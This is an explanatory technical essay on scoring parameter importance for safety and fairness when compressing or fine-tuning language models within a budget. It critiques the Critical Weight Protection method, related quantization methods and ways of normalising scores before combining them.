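# Weighing several alignment properties when a model must be compressed or fine-tuned within a budget

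## Which properties, which budget, and how importance is scored

A large language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called parameters. Its alignment properties are the behaviours developers want it to keep, such as refusing harmful requests, treating social groups equally, telling the truth and taking care with private data. Compression makes a model smaller so that it fits cheaper hardware, and fine-tuning trains it further for a particular use. Both are routine, and both change the parameters, which may weaken some of these properties even when general ability stays intact.

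Suppose an engineer must shrink a model that stores each parameter in 16 bits. Most parameters will be reduced to 4 bits, but there is enough memory to keep some at 16. The engineer estimates which parameters matter most for safety and which matter most for fairness, and the two lists only partly overlap. The memory can't fit both lists at 16 bits, so each parameter kept only for safety takes space that could have gone to one that matters for fairness. The engineer therefore has to decide, explicitly or by default, how much weight to give each property.

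Safety here means not producing harmful output, and researchers usually measure it by how often a model refuses or complies with harmful requests. Fairness means equal treatment of social groups, and researchers usually measure it by a model's preference for stereotyped sentences and the gaps in its performance between groups. Both definitions follow Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, which presents a method for weighing the two properties within a budget.

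### Quantization, pruning and the budget

Quantization stores parameters with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so each parameter is rounded to a nearby permitted value, which introduces an error. Pruning is more drastic because it sets parameters to zero or removes them. Both are used mostly to save memory. In *SqueezeLLM*, Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2023) report that LLaMA-65B, a model with 65 billion parameters, needs at least 130 gigabytes when each parameter takes 16 bits. They also found that when such a model generates text for one request at a time, its speed is limited by loading parameters from memory rather than by arithmetic, so a smaller model is also faster.

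The resource budget is the limit on what the engineer can keep. If a share k of the parameters stays at 16 bits and the rest go to 4, the average is

16k + 4(1 − k) bits per parameter.

At k = 0.6 this gives 11.2 bits, and at k = 0.2 it gives 6.4. Al Hakim and colleagues tested k = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes before compression, 11.2 or 6.4 after it, and 4 if nothing is protected. Protection at k = 0.6 therefore gives up 7.2 of the 12 gigabytes that full quantization would have saved. Other budgets are much tighter. In one SqueezeLLM configuration, Kim and colleagues kept 0.45% of the values at full precision and stored the rest in 3 bits, for an average of about 3.06 bits.

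These averages leave out the storage needed to record each parameter's precision. Scattered exceptions also fit badly with the way graphics processors store and multiply matrices, so in practice the engineer chooses among groups of parameters. *AlignQuant* (2026) assigns precision to rectangular tiles of parameters, and *MixQuant* (Misra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) assigns between 3 and 8 bits to whole modules, the matrices from which a model's layers are built.

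The same budget can produce results of different quality. Misra and colleagues compared several ways of fitting Llama-3.2-3B into about 1.25 gigabytes. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, ranged from 12.4 for the best plan to 17.1 for the worst.

### What plays the part of the budget in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the budget can be the number of parameters that training may change, rather than a number of bits. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small number of parameters, and *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) reports how safety and fairness change when developers use it. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) uses importance scores from pruning to choose which few parameters to train.

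Data can be the scarce resource instead. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Tug of War Within*, fine-tuned models on only thousands of examples because good ones are hard to obtain. When examples are limited, using more to teach one property leaves fewer to teach another. A developer may also limit how far the model drifts from the original, either by penalizing large changes or by freezing some parameters. Protecting a parameter then means preventing training from changing it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, describe this as a central reason for locating safety-critical parameters.

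### From a loss to an importance score

An importance score estimates how much a property suffers if a given parameter changes. Measuring this directly would require changing parameters one at a time and retesting the model after each change, which is infeasible with billions of parameters. Scoring methods therefore usually start from a loss, a number that rises as the model behaves worse on a set of examples. The examples may be harmful requests paired with refusals for safety, or pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, for fairness.

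Let L be the loss for one property, wᵢ a parameter, and dᵢ the change that compression makes to it. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, gives

change in L ≈ Σ gᵢdᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢdᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ,

where the last sum runs over all i and j that differ. The gradient gᵢ is the slope of the loss along parameter i. The second derivative hᵢᵢ is its curvature, or how fast that slope changes, and hᵢⱼ records how a change in one parameter alters the effect of a change in another. All the second derivatives together form a matrix, the Hessian. For eight billion parameters it would have more than 10¹⁹ entries, so every practical score throws most of it away.

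The first-order score keeps only the first sum. Pruning sets wᵢ to zero, so dᵢ = −wᵢ, and the estimated effect is the parameter times its gradient. Qian and colleagues average the absolute value of this product over examples, once with fairness data and once with privacy data. This takes little compute because training software already produces gradients. But the score leaves out curvature, which accounts for most of the damage near a minimum of the loss, where the average slope is close to zero.

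The second-order score instead drops the first-order term and keeps the second-order one. It goes back to *Optimal Brain Damage*, in which Le Cun, Denker and Solla pruned a small network that read handwritten digits. They assumed that training had converged, so that the first sum vanishes; that the effects of separate deletions add up, which removes the last sum; and that terms beyond the second order are negligible. The score for deleting a parameter is then ½hᵢᵢwᵢ². *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) sorts pruning methods by which of the two terms they keep.

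Even the diagonal entries hᵢᵢ are awkward to compute for a language model, and many methods replace them with the mean squared gradient,

Fᵢᵢ = average of gᵢ² over the examples.

This is an estimate of the diagonal of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply a model's predicted probabilities respond to its parameters. The gradient can be set to zero in one step and squared in the next because only its average over examples vanishes. If a parameter has slopes of +2 and −2 on two examples, the mean is 0 and the mean square is 4. A parameter with slopes of +0.1 and −0.1 also has a mean of 0, but its mean square is 0.01, so the model is less sensitive to it. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) therefore interprets the mean square as the variance of the gradient.

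Kim and colleagues put these steps together for rounding in SqueezeLLM. With Q(wᵢ) for the rounded value of wᵢ, their estimate of the damage is

Σ Fᵢᵢ(wᵢ − Q(wᵢ))².

The constant ½ has gone, which makes no difference to the ranking.

Squared gradients can replace curvature under certain conditions. *Not All Tasks Quantize Equally* (2026) derives that the two are equal when the likelihood is correctly specified and the average is taken over the whole population of data. *Less is MoE* (2026) distinguishes the true Fisher information, which averages over outputs drawn from the model itself, from the empirical Fisher information, which uses the answers in a dataset. Practical methods use the empirical kind.

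These conditions are unlikely to hold for alignment properties. A model that has converged on its training loss need not be at a minimum of a separate fairness loss. The slope of the fairness loss may be far from zero, in which case rounding could improve fairness as easily as harm it, but the squared gradient gives the same importance score either way. Al Hakim and colleagues also define their fairness loss as the gap between the losses on a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped continuation, which is not itself a log-likelihood. Its squared gradient is still a reasonable measure of sensitivity, but the justification for using it is how well it works in practice. *Not All Tasks Quantize Equally* offers some encouragement, reporting a correlation of 0.88 between a Fisher-based score and measured quantization loss, though its model processes images and the losses concern visual geometry.

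### What the scores leave out

| Score | Value for parameter i | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | absolute value of wᵢgᵢ | curvature, interactions |
| Second-order | ½hᵢᵢdᵢ² | slope, interactions |
| Squared gradient | Fᵢᵢ | size of the change, direction of the slope, interactions |
| Squared gradient with rounding error | Fᵢᵢdᵢ² | direction of the slope, interactions |

The size of the change matters because a sensitive parameter may already be close to a permitted value. Suppose one parameter has a mean squared gradient of 4 and a rounding error of 0.01, and another has a mean squared gradient of 1 and an error of 0.05. The squared gradient alone ranks the first higher. Multiplying each squared gradient by the squared error gives damage estimates of 0.0004 and 0.0025, so rounding the second parameter does an estimated six times as much damage. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery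 Steps* (2026) notes the same problem in pruning, where the squared gradient does not depend on the deleted parameter's size.

Misra and colleagues allocated bits once with a Fisher score alone and once with a score that combines Hessian-based sensitivity with rounding error. The combined score gave higher average accuracy on general-ability tasks in 16 of 18 settings. This supports including rounding error but doesn't isolate its effect, because the two scores also estimate sensitivity differently. For safety, *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) bases its score on both the gradient and the size of the parameter change, and replaces the usual loss with a direct rating of the model's answers to harmful requests.

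Interactions between parameters are harder to restore, because no score assigned to single parameters can express them. Suppose a model uses two parameters only through their sum, and the damage is half the square of the change in that sum. Changing either parameter by 1 does 0.5 damage. Changing both by +1 does 2, twice the total of their separate scores, while changing one by +1 and the other by −1 does none.

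The diagonal score rates each parameter separately and so ignores interactions between parameters. How much this matters depends on how many parameters change and by how much. In the digit-reading network of Le Cun and colleagues, the sum of the scores predicted the damage well until about 30% of the 2,578 parameters were gone, and then underestimated it. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found large interactions in every problem they examined. In a network of nine parameters, they showed that pruning by the diagonal score deleted a parameter the network needed, and retraining could not make up for the loss.

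*GuidedQuant* (Kim, El Halabi and colleagues, 2025) also found strong interactions between parameters in a language model, Llama-2-7B. Its method accounts for the interactions between parameters that feed the same output of a layer. At about 2 bits per parameter, it reached a perplexity of 8.83, against 39.58 for SqueezeLLM and 5.12 for the uncompressed model. Some of the improvement over SqueezeLLM comes from a different rounding algorithm, and 2 bits is an extreme setting. Misra and colleagues found a dependence between layers too, with a module's measured sensitivity varying by up to a factor of 100 to 1,000 depending on the precision of the modules before it. They average over random settings of those earlier modules to get one score per module, but the dependence remains.

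A score also depends on the examples used to compute it. Li and colleagues selected the top safety parameters of four models with ten different safety datasets. With the first-order score, between 28% and 46% of the parameters that appeared in any selection appeared in all ten. This overlap is far greater than chance, since ten random selections of 1% of the parameters would share practically none, but an engineer who switches datasets will still protect a partly different set.

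Two properties can depend on the same parameter but require different values for it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, restored 90% of safety performance by intervening on about 5% of a model's neurons, the units that its parameters connect. Those neurons overlapped heavily with the ones important for helpfulness, but the two properties required different patterns of activity in them. This does little harm in compression, because keeping a parameter at its original value serves both properties. But fine-tuning changes parameters, so a parameter that scores high for both properties may be a source of conflict between them.

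### The selection problem

The engineer divides the parameters into groups and uses the scores to choose which to protect. Protecting a group takes extra bits, and its benefit for each property is the increase in that property's loss that it prevents. The aim is to make these benefits as large as possible while keeping the total extra bits within the budget. Misra and colleagues treat bit allocation as a version of the knapsack problem, in which a traveller fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items.

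The benefit of a group of parameters is the sum of their individual benefits. *SFMP* (2026) shows that, once interactions between parameters are removed, the expected rise in the loss is a sum of independent contributions, one per parameter. This result justifies adding benefits within one property, where every term is a change in the same loss, but not adding a change in the safety loss to a change in the fairness loss.

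With one property and groups of equal size, the solution is to rank the groups by importance and protect them from the top until the budget runs out. Two properties give two rankings, so "as large as possible" no longer has a single meaning. Some options can still be ruled out without weighing the properties against each other. An option is Pareto optimal when no other option is better on one property and at least as good on all the rest, and the outcomes of all such options form the Pareto front. An engineer who cares about both properties has no reason to choose an option whose outcome is not on the front.

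In a small example with invented numbers, a model has five equal-sized groups of parameters. The budget allows two groups to stay at 16 bits while the other three go to 4, an average of 8.8 bits per parameter. The example assumes that the benefit of keeping two groups at 16 bits is the sum of their individual benefits.

| Group | Safety benefit | Fairness benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 0 |
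| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 8 |
| E | 1 | 9 |

A and B serve mainly safety, D and E mainly fairness, and C serves both moderately. There are ten possible pairs, of which five are Pareto optimal:

| Protected pair | Total safety | Total fairness |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 17 | 1 |
| AC | 13 | 5 |
| AE | 10 | 10 |
| CE | 5 | 13 |
| DE | 1 | 17 |

Each of the other five pairs is worse than a Pareto-optimal pair on both properties. AD and BE, both at (9, 9), and BD, at (8, 8), are worse than AE. BC, at (12, 4), is worse than AC, and CD, at (4, 12), is worse than CE. Group B is worse than group A on both properties, but AB is still Pareto-optimal because the budget allows two groups and B is the second-best for safety.

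Each step down the table trades safety for fairness, but the rate varies. Moving from AB to AC loses 4 points of safety and gains 4 of fairness; AC to AE loses 3 and gains 5; AE to CE loses 5 and gains 3; and CE to DE again loses 4 and gains 4. Whether any of these trades is worthwhile depends on how many points of fairness a point of safety is worth, which the scores don't show.

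## Adding the importance scores as they stand

The simplest method is to add each parameter's safety and fairness scores and protect the parameters with the highest totals. If the total damage equals the sum of the damage from each separate change, this is also the best choice for an engineer who can say how much each property counts.

### When a sum gives the best selection

Suppose the engineer wants to minimize a·L(safety) + b·L(fairness), where a and b are the objective weights, the numbers that say how much one property counts against the other. Let sᵢ be the rise in the safety loss when group i goes to 4 bits, and fᵢ the rise in the fairness loss. If these rises add across groups, the total damage is

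Σ (a·sᵢ + b·fᵢ), summed over the unprotected groups.

The sum of a·sᵢ + b·fᵢ over all groups is fixed, so the estimated loss is smallest when the protected groups account for as much of that sum as possible. As with a single property, the engineer ranks equal-sized groups by this combined score and protects them from the top until the budget is used up. No other selection within the budget has a lower estimated loss, so the engineer doesn't need to search through combinations.

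Each additional property adds one term to the sum. The only significant extra computation is one more pass over a set of examples to compute gradients, since adding and sorting take almost no time. If every objective weight is positive, the selection is also Pareto optimal on the estimated losses, because an option that was better on one property and no worse on the rest would have a higher total. Researchers who train one model on several tasks at once have also defended plain weighted sums.

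In the five-group example, with both objectives weighted at one, the totals are 10 for A, 8 for B, 8 for C, 8 for D and 10 for E. The engineer would protect A and E, which together have 10 points of safety and 10 of fairness. No other pair totals more than 18. If safety counted double, the totals would be 19, 16, 12, 8 and 11, and the engineer would protect A and B.

### Whether damage adds up

Measurements on whole layers suggest that damage often saturates, meaning that a model that already contains errors loses less from the next one. Adding up the damage each layer does alone then overstates the total. *SaturQ* (2026) measured the damage to next-word prediction for all 256 combinations of quantized and unquantized layers among eight consecutive layers from the middle of each of four language models. In three Qwen3 models, quantizing a layer on its own did, on average, between 2.2 and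 8.3 times as much damage as quantizing it after one other layer. In Llama-3.2-3B the factor was 1.2.

Isolated scores can put the units in quite the wrong order. The sum would still pick the right layers if saturation shrank every layer's damage by the same proportion, because the ranking would not change. But when the researchers compared each unit's isolated damage with its Shapley value, which is the damage it adds averaged over the orders in which the units could be quantized, the rank correlation was 0.15 in one test and 0.63 in another.

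Importance scores also depend on the precision of the model used to measure them. *ScaleBITS* (2026) reports that derivatives computed on the full-precision model no longer describe the loss accurately after aggressive quantization. Its reference measure therefore keeps the model at 3 bits and restores one layer at a time to 16, which is closer to the engineer's real situation. *CoopQ* (2025) instead estimates Shapley values while gradually lowering the layers' precision.

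The *SaturQ* measurements concern next-word prediction, and damage to safety and fairness may level off at different rates. If safety damage levelled off early and fairness damage did not, scores measured in isolation would overstate the benefit of protecting safety, and adding them would give safety too much of the budget.

### How Critical Weight Protection builds its sum

Al Hakim and colleagues apply the raw sum to safety and fairness in a method they call Critical Weight Protection, where "weight" means parameter. They compute their fairness loss on pairs of continuations from StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotypes:

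L(fair) = |CE(stereotyped) − CE(anti-stereotyped)|.

CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a text. If a model gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it gives them equal probabilities, the loss is zero.

The importance of a parameter for fairness, I(fair), is the squared gradient of this loss, averaged over 128 examples. Squaring removes the gradient's sign, so a pair on which the model is almost neutral counts as much as one on which it is strongly biased, provided the gap is equally sensitive to the parameter in both. The score is high for parameters that can change the model's preference between the two continuations, whether or not that preference is currently a problem.

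For safety, Al Hakim and colleagues use the cross-entropy on AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, again with 128 examples. They don't specify whether the answers they score are refusals or compliant replies.

They then subtract each parameter's importance for general ability, multiplied by a number β. For the fairness score they measure general importance on English Wikipedia text. For the safety score they use Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, because it has the same single-turn form as AdvBench. This gives

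FAIRSCORE = I(fair) − β·I(Wikipedia)

SAFESCORE = I(safe) − β·I(Dolly)

and the final score is their sum:

I(fair) + I(safe) − β·[I(Wikipedia) + I(Dolly)].

The share k of parameters with the highest final scores stays at 16 bits, and the rest go to 4.

As written, the formula subtracts general importance twice, once for each dataset. With β = 1, a parameter with importance 3 for fairness, 2 for safety, 4 on Wikipedia and 1 on Dolly gets a final score of 0. A second parameter with importance 1 for fairness, 1 for safety and 0 on both general datasets scores 2, so the method protects it first, although rounding the first parameter would harm both properties more.

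Subtracting the general-ability score departs from the argument for the sum. Ranking by the final score would be optimal if the combined loss gave general ability a negative weight, but that would count damage to general ability as a gain, which nobody wants. The subtraction may still be useful for finding parameters specific to safety and fairness, but the justification has to come from experiments.

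The formula also has no visible objective weights, so safety and fairness each have a weight of one in whatever units their losses use. Squaring magnifies any difference in those units. If a program sums the loss over a 20-word answer instead of averaging it, the gradient becomes 20 times as large and the importance score 400 times as large, which could give one property nearly the whole budget. Al Hakim and colleagues don't report how large the two scores are or how much the two sets of top parameters overlap, so it is unclear whether their sum balances the properties or mostly follows one of them. They don't rescale the importance scores before adding them, although they do rescale when summarizing fairness across benchmarks, where they divide each metric's changes by the largest one before averaging.

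### Where the subtraction comes from

The subtraction makes more sense in the method that inspired it. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *FairQuantize*, wanted to narrow the gap between two groups of patients in models that diagnose skin disease from images. They scored each parameter by

½dᵢ²(hᵢᵢ(unprivileged) − β·hᵢᵢ(privileged)),

where dᵢ is the rounding error and hᵢᵢ the curvature of the loss for each group. The privileged group is the one on which the model performs better. Guo and colleagues quantized the parameters with the lowest scores, those that mattered much to the privileged group and little to the other. An earlier method, *FairPrune* (2022), removed such parameters altogether.

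Here quantization is meant to make the model fairer, and some loss for the privileged group is intended because it narrows the gap. Al Hakim and colleagues adapt this by treating general ability as the privileged group and safety and fairness as the unprivileged ones. But making a language model less capable in general doesn't make it safer, so the reason for subtracting doesn't apply to their version. They also leave out the rounding error dᵢ and replace the curvature with the squared gradient.

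Both terms in FairQuantize come from the same classification loss, measured on two groups of patients, so they share a unit. In reply to a reviewer, Guo and colleagues described β as a ratio of objective weights, so a score of three times one importance minus twice the other has β = 2/3, and they searched over values of β. Critical Weight Protection adds scores from two different losses and has no corresponding number for the balance between them.

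FairQuantize gave good results, but they depended partly on retraining. On Fitzpatrick-17k, a set of 16,577 clinical images, quantizing 20% of the parameters reduced the gap in error rates between lighter and darker skin from 0.182 to 0.135, while precision rose for both groups. Guo and colleagues retrained the remaining parameters after each round of quantization. When they skipped this step, precision typically fell as fairness improved, and the best β seemed to vary with the task. In *FairQuant*, Woergaard and Selvan (2026) later tested FairQuantize on the same images with a different network, ResNet18. At about 4.9 bits, FairQuantize left a gap of 14.9 percentage points between groups, wider than the full-precision model's 12.9. Woergaard and Selvan's own method rescales the groups' scores and takes the largest instead of combining the raw scores.

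### How much damage there was to prevent

Before testing protection, Al Hakim and colleagues measured how ordinary quantization affects instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Two of their five quantization methods, GPTQ and AWQ, store parameters in 4 bits. The other three, SmoothQuant, FP8 and LLM.int8(), use 8 bits for both parameters and activations, the values passed between layers. SmoothQuant made nearly all of Gemma's answers unusable, so they dropped that pairing from their later analysis.

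Fairness changed little at 4 bits. A StereoSet score of 50 means that a model prefers stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equally often, and neither 4-bit method moved any model more than half a point further from 50. On MBBQ, a test of stereotyped answers in four languages, bias scores can range from −1 to 1, and no 4-bit change exceeded 0.009. The largest loss was on Jigsaw, which tests whether a model recognizes toxic comments equally well when they mention different groups. Gemma's score there fell from 0.487 to 0.412 under AWQ, but guessing would score 0.5, so Gemma had shown almost no ability on this task before compression.

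Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, found similar stability in larger and newer models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Down to 4.0 bits per parameter, the rate at which the models challenged, corrected or declined to continue a stereotype stayed within 5 percentage points of the full-precision rate. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points. Compression to 4 bits therefore leaves little damage for fairness protection to prevent, so a test at harsher compression would be more informative.

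Safety suffered more, though unevenly. GPTQ cut Llama's accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safe behaviour, from 76.5% to 34.7%, while AWQ left it at 75.9%. On MultiJail, which puts harmful requests to a model in several languages, AWQ reduced Llama's share of safe answers by 2.6 points in English, 5.6 in Korean and 7.2 in Arabic. Al Hakim and colleagues count an answer as invalid if it is nonsensical or has nothing to do with the request, and the full breakdown for Llama changes the meaning of those losses:

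| Language and version | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, full precision | 15.2% | 26.3% | 58.1% |
| Korean, AWQ | 9.6% | 22.4% | 67.6% |
| Arabic, full precision | 31.9% | 21.4% | 46.0% |
| Arabic, AWQ | 24.7% | 11.1% | 63.8% |

The unsafe share fell too. Llama was losing its ability to answer in these languages at all, which is more a failure of general competence than of safety. By contrast, the unsafe share of Gemma's answers in Korean rose from 40.8% to 45.0% under AWQ.

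### What protection changed

Al Hakim and colleagues tested protection mainly on AWQ, with k = 0.6 and β = 1. In several results, the protected model scored between the fully quantized model and the original, as we would expect if protection preserved the original's behavior. With protection, Gemma's Jigsaw score recovered from 0.412 to 0.477. Its rate of harmful answers on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 instructions that a model should refuse, rose from 5.4% to 8.0% under AWQ and fell to 6.6% with protection. In a small additional test with GPTQ on Qwen, protection also improved both safety measures and the Jigsaw score, and left the StereoSet score almost unchanged.

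General ability did not drop despite the subtraction. On AlpacaEval, where another model compares answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, the protected Llama won 74.4% of comparisons, up from 66.8% at full precision. With plain AWQ, it won 72.1%. Rounding parameters is unlikely to have made Llama that much better at following instructions, so differences of several points on this test are weak evidence of a change in ability.

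The results for smaller budgets cover only Llama. They include a comparison with SNIP, a form of the first-order score. Q-resafe, a method for repairing safety after quantization, uses SNIP to find safety-critical parameters.

| Share protected, scoring | StereoSet (50 is neutral) | Jigsaw (higher is better) | Harmful answers, Do-Not-Answer | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (full precision) | 49.76 | 0.739 | 6.07% | 9.67% |
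| None (plain AWQ) | 50.43 | 0.732 | 5.96% | 9.00% |
| 0.6, summed score | 49.96 | 0.743 | 4.26% | 7.33% |
| 0.6, SNIP | 49.89 | 0.741 | 3.80% | 8.33% |
| 0.4, summed score | 49.95 | 0.741 | 5.08% | 7.00% |
| 0.4, SNIP | 49.71 | 0.740 | 4.01% | 8.00% |
| 0.2, summed score | 49.80 | 0.743 | 4.79% | 6.67% |
| 0.2, SNIP | 49.36 | 0.730 | 3.44% | 9.33% |

Most of these differences are small in absolute terms. HEx-PHI has 300 harmful prompts, so the summed score's results at the three budgets amount to 22, 21 and 20 harmful answers, compared with 29 at full precision. The Jigsaw figures are also uncertain, because the paper gives two values for Llama at full precision, 0.739 in its main results and 0.567 in its appendix. A gain of 0.004 is weak evidence of improvement when the baseline itself varies by that much.

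### Whether safety and fairness competed

At k = 0.6, the budget could hold the top 30% of parameters for safety and the top 30% for fairness even if the two lists did not overlap. Almost any reasonable way of combining the scores would therefore protect the most important parameters on both lists. Choosing which parameters to protect becomes hard when the protected share is closer to 1%. *ScaleBITS* uses that share to compare sensitivity scores, with all other parameters at 3 bits.

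The runs at k = 0.2 come closer to such a test, and one result is hard to reconcile with the additive argument. With β = 1, Llama's SafetyBench accuracy was 73.8%, about two points below plain AWQ, which protects no parameters. The benchmark has more than 11,000 questions, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. If benefits simply added up, keeping extra parameters at full precision could not make the expected result worse. Interactions between parameters could explain the drop if restoring one parameter removes a rounding error that had been cancelling another.

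Al Hakim and colleagues also varied β from 0.5 to 1.5 and found that it made little difference. At k = 0.6, for example, Llama's rate of harmful answers on Do-Not-Answer stayed between 4.3% and 5.3%, and its Jigsaw score did not change. They conclude that extensive tuning is unnecessary. That may be right for the trade-off they varied, which was between general ability and the combination of safety and fairness. But β multiplies only the general terms, and I(safe) and I(fair) kept equal objective weights throughout, so the experiment did not test what happens when safety counts twice or half as much as fairness.

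The most direct test of whether safety and fairness compete for the budget would be to protect each alone and compare the results with those of the summed score at the same budget. None of the experiments does this with the method's own scores. The closest is the comparison with SNIP, which selects parameters for safety only. At k = 0.2, SNIP produced fewer harmful answers on Do-Not-Answer than the summed score (3.4% against 4.8%) but worse fairness on StereoSet and Jigsaw, as one would expect if the two properties competed for the budget. On HEx-PHI, however, SNIP was less safe than the summed score. SNIP also uses a different formula, so the comparison can't separate the effect of adding fairness from the effect of scoring parameters differently.

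An experiment on Gemma reversed the fairness score, so that general importance raised a parameter's score and fairness importance lowered it. Protecting 60% of the parameters on this basis gave a StereoSet score of 51.6, further from neutral than the 50.5 of plain AWQ. The direction of the score evidently matters, at least for this model and benchmark. The experiment had no safety term, so it can't show how fairness and safety should be combined.

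### Gains beyond the original model

The study's largest improvements are also the hardest to credit to preservation. With protection, Llama's share of safe answers on MultiJail rose from 15.2% at full precision to 66.1% in Korean, and from 31.9% to 89.1% in Arabic. Keeping every parameter at 16 bits would only have matched the full-precision scores, so the gains must come from the parameters that were still rounded or from some difference between the test runs.

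In Korean, 26.3% of the original model's answers were unsafe. Even if all of them had become safe, the safe share would have reached only 41.6%, so at least another 24.5 points must have come from requests that previously got an invalid answer. In Arabic, the minimum is about 36 points. Much of the gain therefore came from usable answers to requests where the original model had produced nonsense or something irrelevant. A model that had become quicker to refuse would show this pattern, and so would one run with different generation settings. The Korean baseline was also unstable, as the invalid share had a standard deviation of 13 points across three runs at full precision. A breakdown of the protected models' answers into unsafe and invalid would help to tell these explanations apart, but Al Hakim and colleagues don't give one.

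## Putting the scores on a common scale before combining them

In the five-group example, adding the raw scores led the engineer to protect A and E, but only because both sets of scores used the same scale. Dividing every fairness score by ten would make the totals 9.1 for A, 8 for B, 4.4 for C, 0.8 for D and 1.9 for E, and the engineer would protect A and B. Multiplying every original fairness score by ten would make the totals 19, 8, 44, 80 and 91, and the engineer would protect D and E. The ranking can change with the units of one term in the sum even though the model stays the same, which is called scale dependence.

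Let r be the weight of fairness relative to safety, whether it comes from the units or from a deliberate choice. The totals are then 17 + r for AB, 10 + 10r for AE and 1 + 17r for DE. AB has the highest total when r is below 7/9, AE when r is between 7/9 and 9/7, and DE when r is above 9/7. A 30% difference in units is therefore enough to change the selection. Someone who sees only the selection can't tell whether fairness received less weight because the engineer considered it less important or because of a programming convention.

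### Where the units come from

Multiplying a loss by a constant c multiplies a first-order score by c and a squared-gradient score by c². With squared gradients, making the fairness loss 14% larger would change the result in the example from AE to DE.

Even the base of the logarithm can do this. Cross-entropy is 1.44 times as large in bits (base-2 logarithms) as in nats (natural logarithms). If one program measured the safety loss in nats and another measured the fairness loss in bits, the squared-gradient scores for fairness would be 2.08 times as large as in nats, and the engineer would protect D and E.

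Differences in practice are often much larger. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIMS*, study multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks at once, and note that the tasks' losses commonly differ by orders of magnitude. One cause they list is the type of loss, which differs between the two scores that Al Hakim and colleagues add. Another is whether the losses are summed or averaged. *AlignQuant*'s language-model loss is an average over tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, so the method multiplies each example's gradient by its number of tokens to recover the gradient of the sum. After squaring, that factor is 100 for an example of 10 tokens and 40,000 for one of 200.

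Whether token gradients are summed or averaged, a property that the engineer tests with long answers gets a different weight from one that the engineer tests with short sentences. If the gradients for different tokens are unrelated and average to zero, they cancel more fully in a mean over 200 tokens than in a mean over 10, so the squared gradient is about a twentieth as large. With sums, the squared gradient for 200 tokens is about twenty times as large as for 10.

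### Rescaling the scores

The simplest fix is to divide each property's scores by their total. In the example both totals are 22, so each score becomes a share of 22. If the fairness scores were ten times as large, their total would be 220 and the shares would be the same, so the engineer would still protect A and E. Objective weights also have the same effect whatever scale the programs used for the losses. An engineer who counts safety double after this step always has r = 1/2 and protects A and B.

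Other methods differ in which changes of scale they cancel and in what they set equal across properties:

| Method | Changes to one property's scores that don't affect the result | What the method sets equal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the total, then sum | multiplying by a positive constant | total importance |
| z-score, then sum | multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | standard deviation |
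| Rank, then sum | any increasing transformation | each step in the ranking |
| MAD-sigmoid, then Soft-OR | multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | typical distance from the median |
| Share of the total, then maximum | multiplying by a positive constant | total importance |

All five lead to A and E in the example, because safety and fairness have the same five scores in a different order. They can lead to different pairs when the scores have different patterns. Suppose every group had 10 more points of fairness. Every pair would gain 20 points, so there would be no reason to prefer a different pair. But the fairness total would rise from 22 to 72, each difference in fairness between groups would be a smaller share of that total, and the engineer who divides by the total would switch to A and B. A z-score avoids this by subtracting the mean before dividing by the standard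 deviation, so the choice stays at A and E.

The z-score's weakness is that it is sensitive to extreme values. If E scored 90 on fairness instead of 9, the standard deviation of the fairness scores would rise from 3.6 to 34.8. D would still score 8, but its lead over B would count for only about a tenth as much. Ranks solve this problem by ignoring the size of every gap, but that also makes them crude. A's one-point lead over B in safety counts the same as B's four-point lead over C.

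Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outliers*, take a middle course in a quantization method called NSDS. They subtract the median from each score and divide by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their own median. The constant makes the result comparable to an ordinary z-score when the scores follow a normal distribution. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then turns each result z into a number between 0 and 1. To combine two such numbers p and q, they use an operation called Soft-OR:

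1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq.

Soft-OR gives a high result if either number is high. In the example, it gives 0.81 for A and E, 0.78 for B and D, and 0.75 for C. The plain sum tied B, C and D, but Soft-OR ranks C last because neither of its scores is high.

An extreme score hardly affects the median, which makes the scale robust. But if more than half of the scores are identical, the MAD is zero. Zhang and colleagues add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, but dividing by such a small number would let even trivial differences push the results close to 0 or 1. This could happen with a property that depends on only a few groups of parameters and has scores of zero for the rest.

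*AlignQuant* computes shares and then takes the larger one instead of adding them. Its two scores measure a tile's importance when the model processes a prompt and when it generates an answer, so a tile that is vital to either phase gets priority. The maximum ignores the smaller share, which can change the ranking. If C had 6 points for each property in the example, the sum would rank it first, with 12, but the maximum would rank it last.

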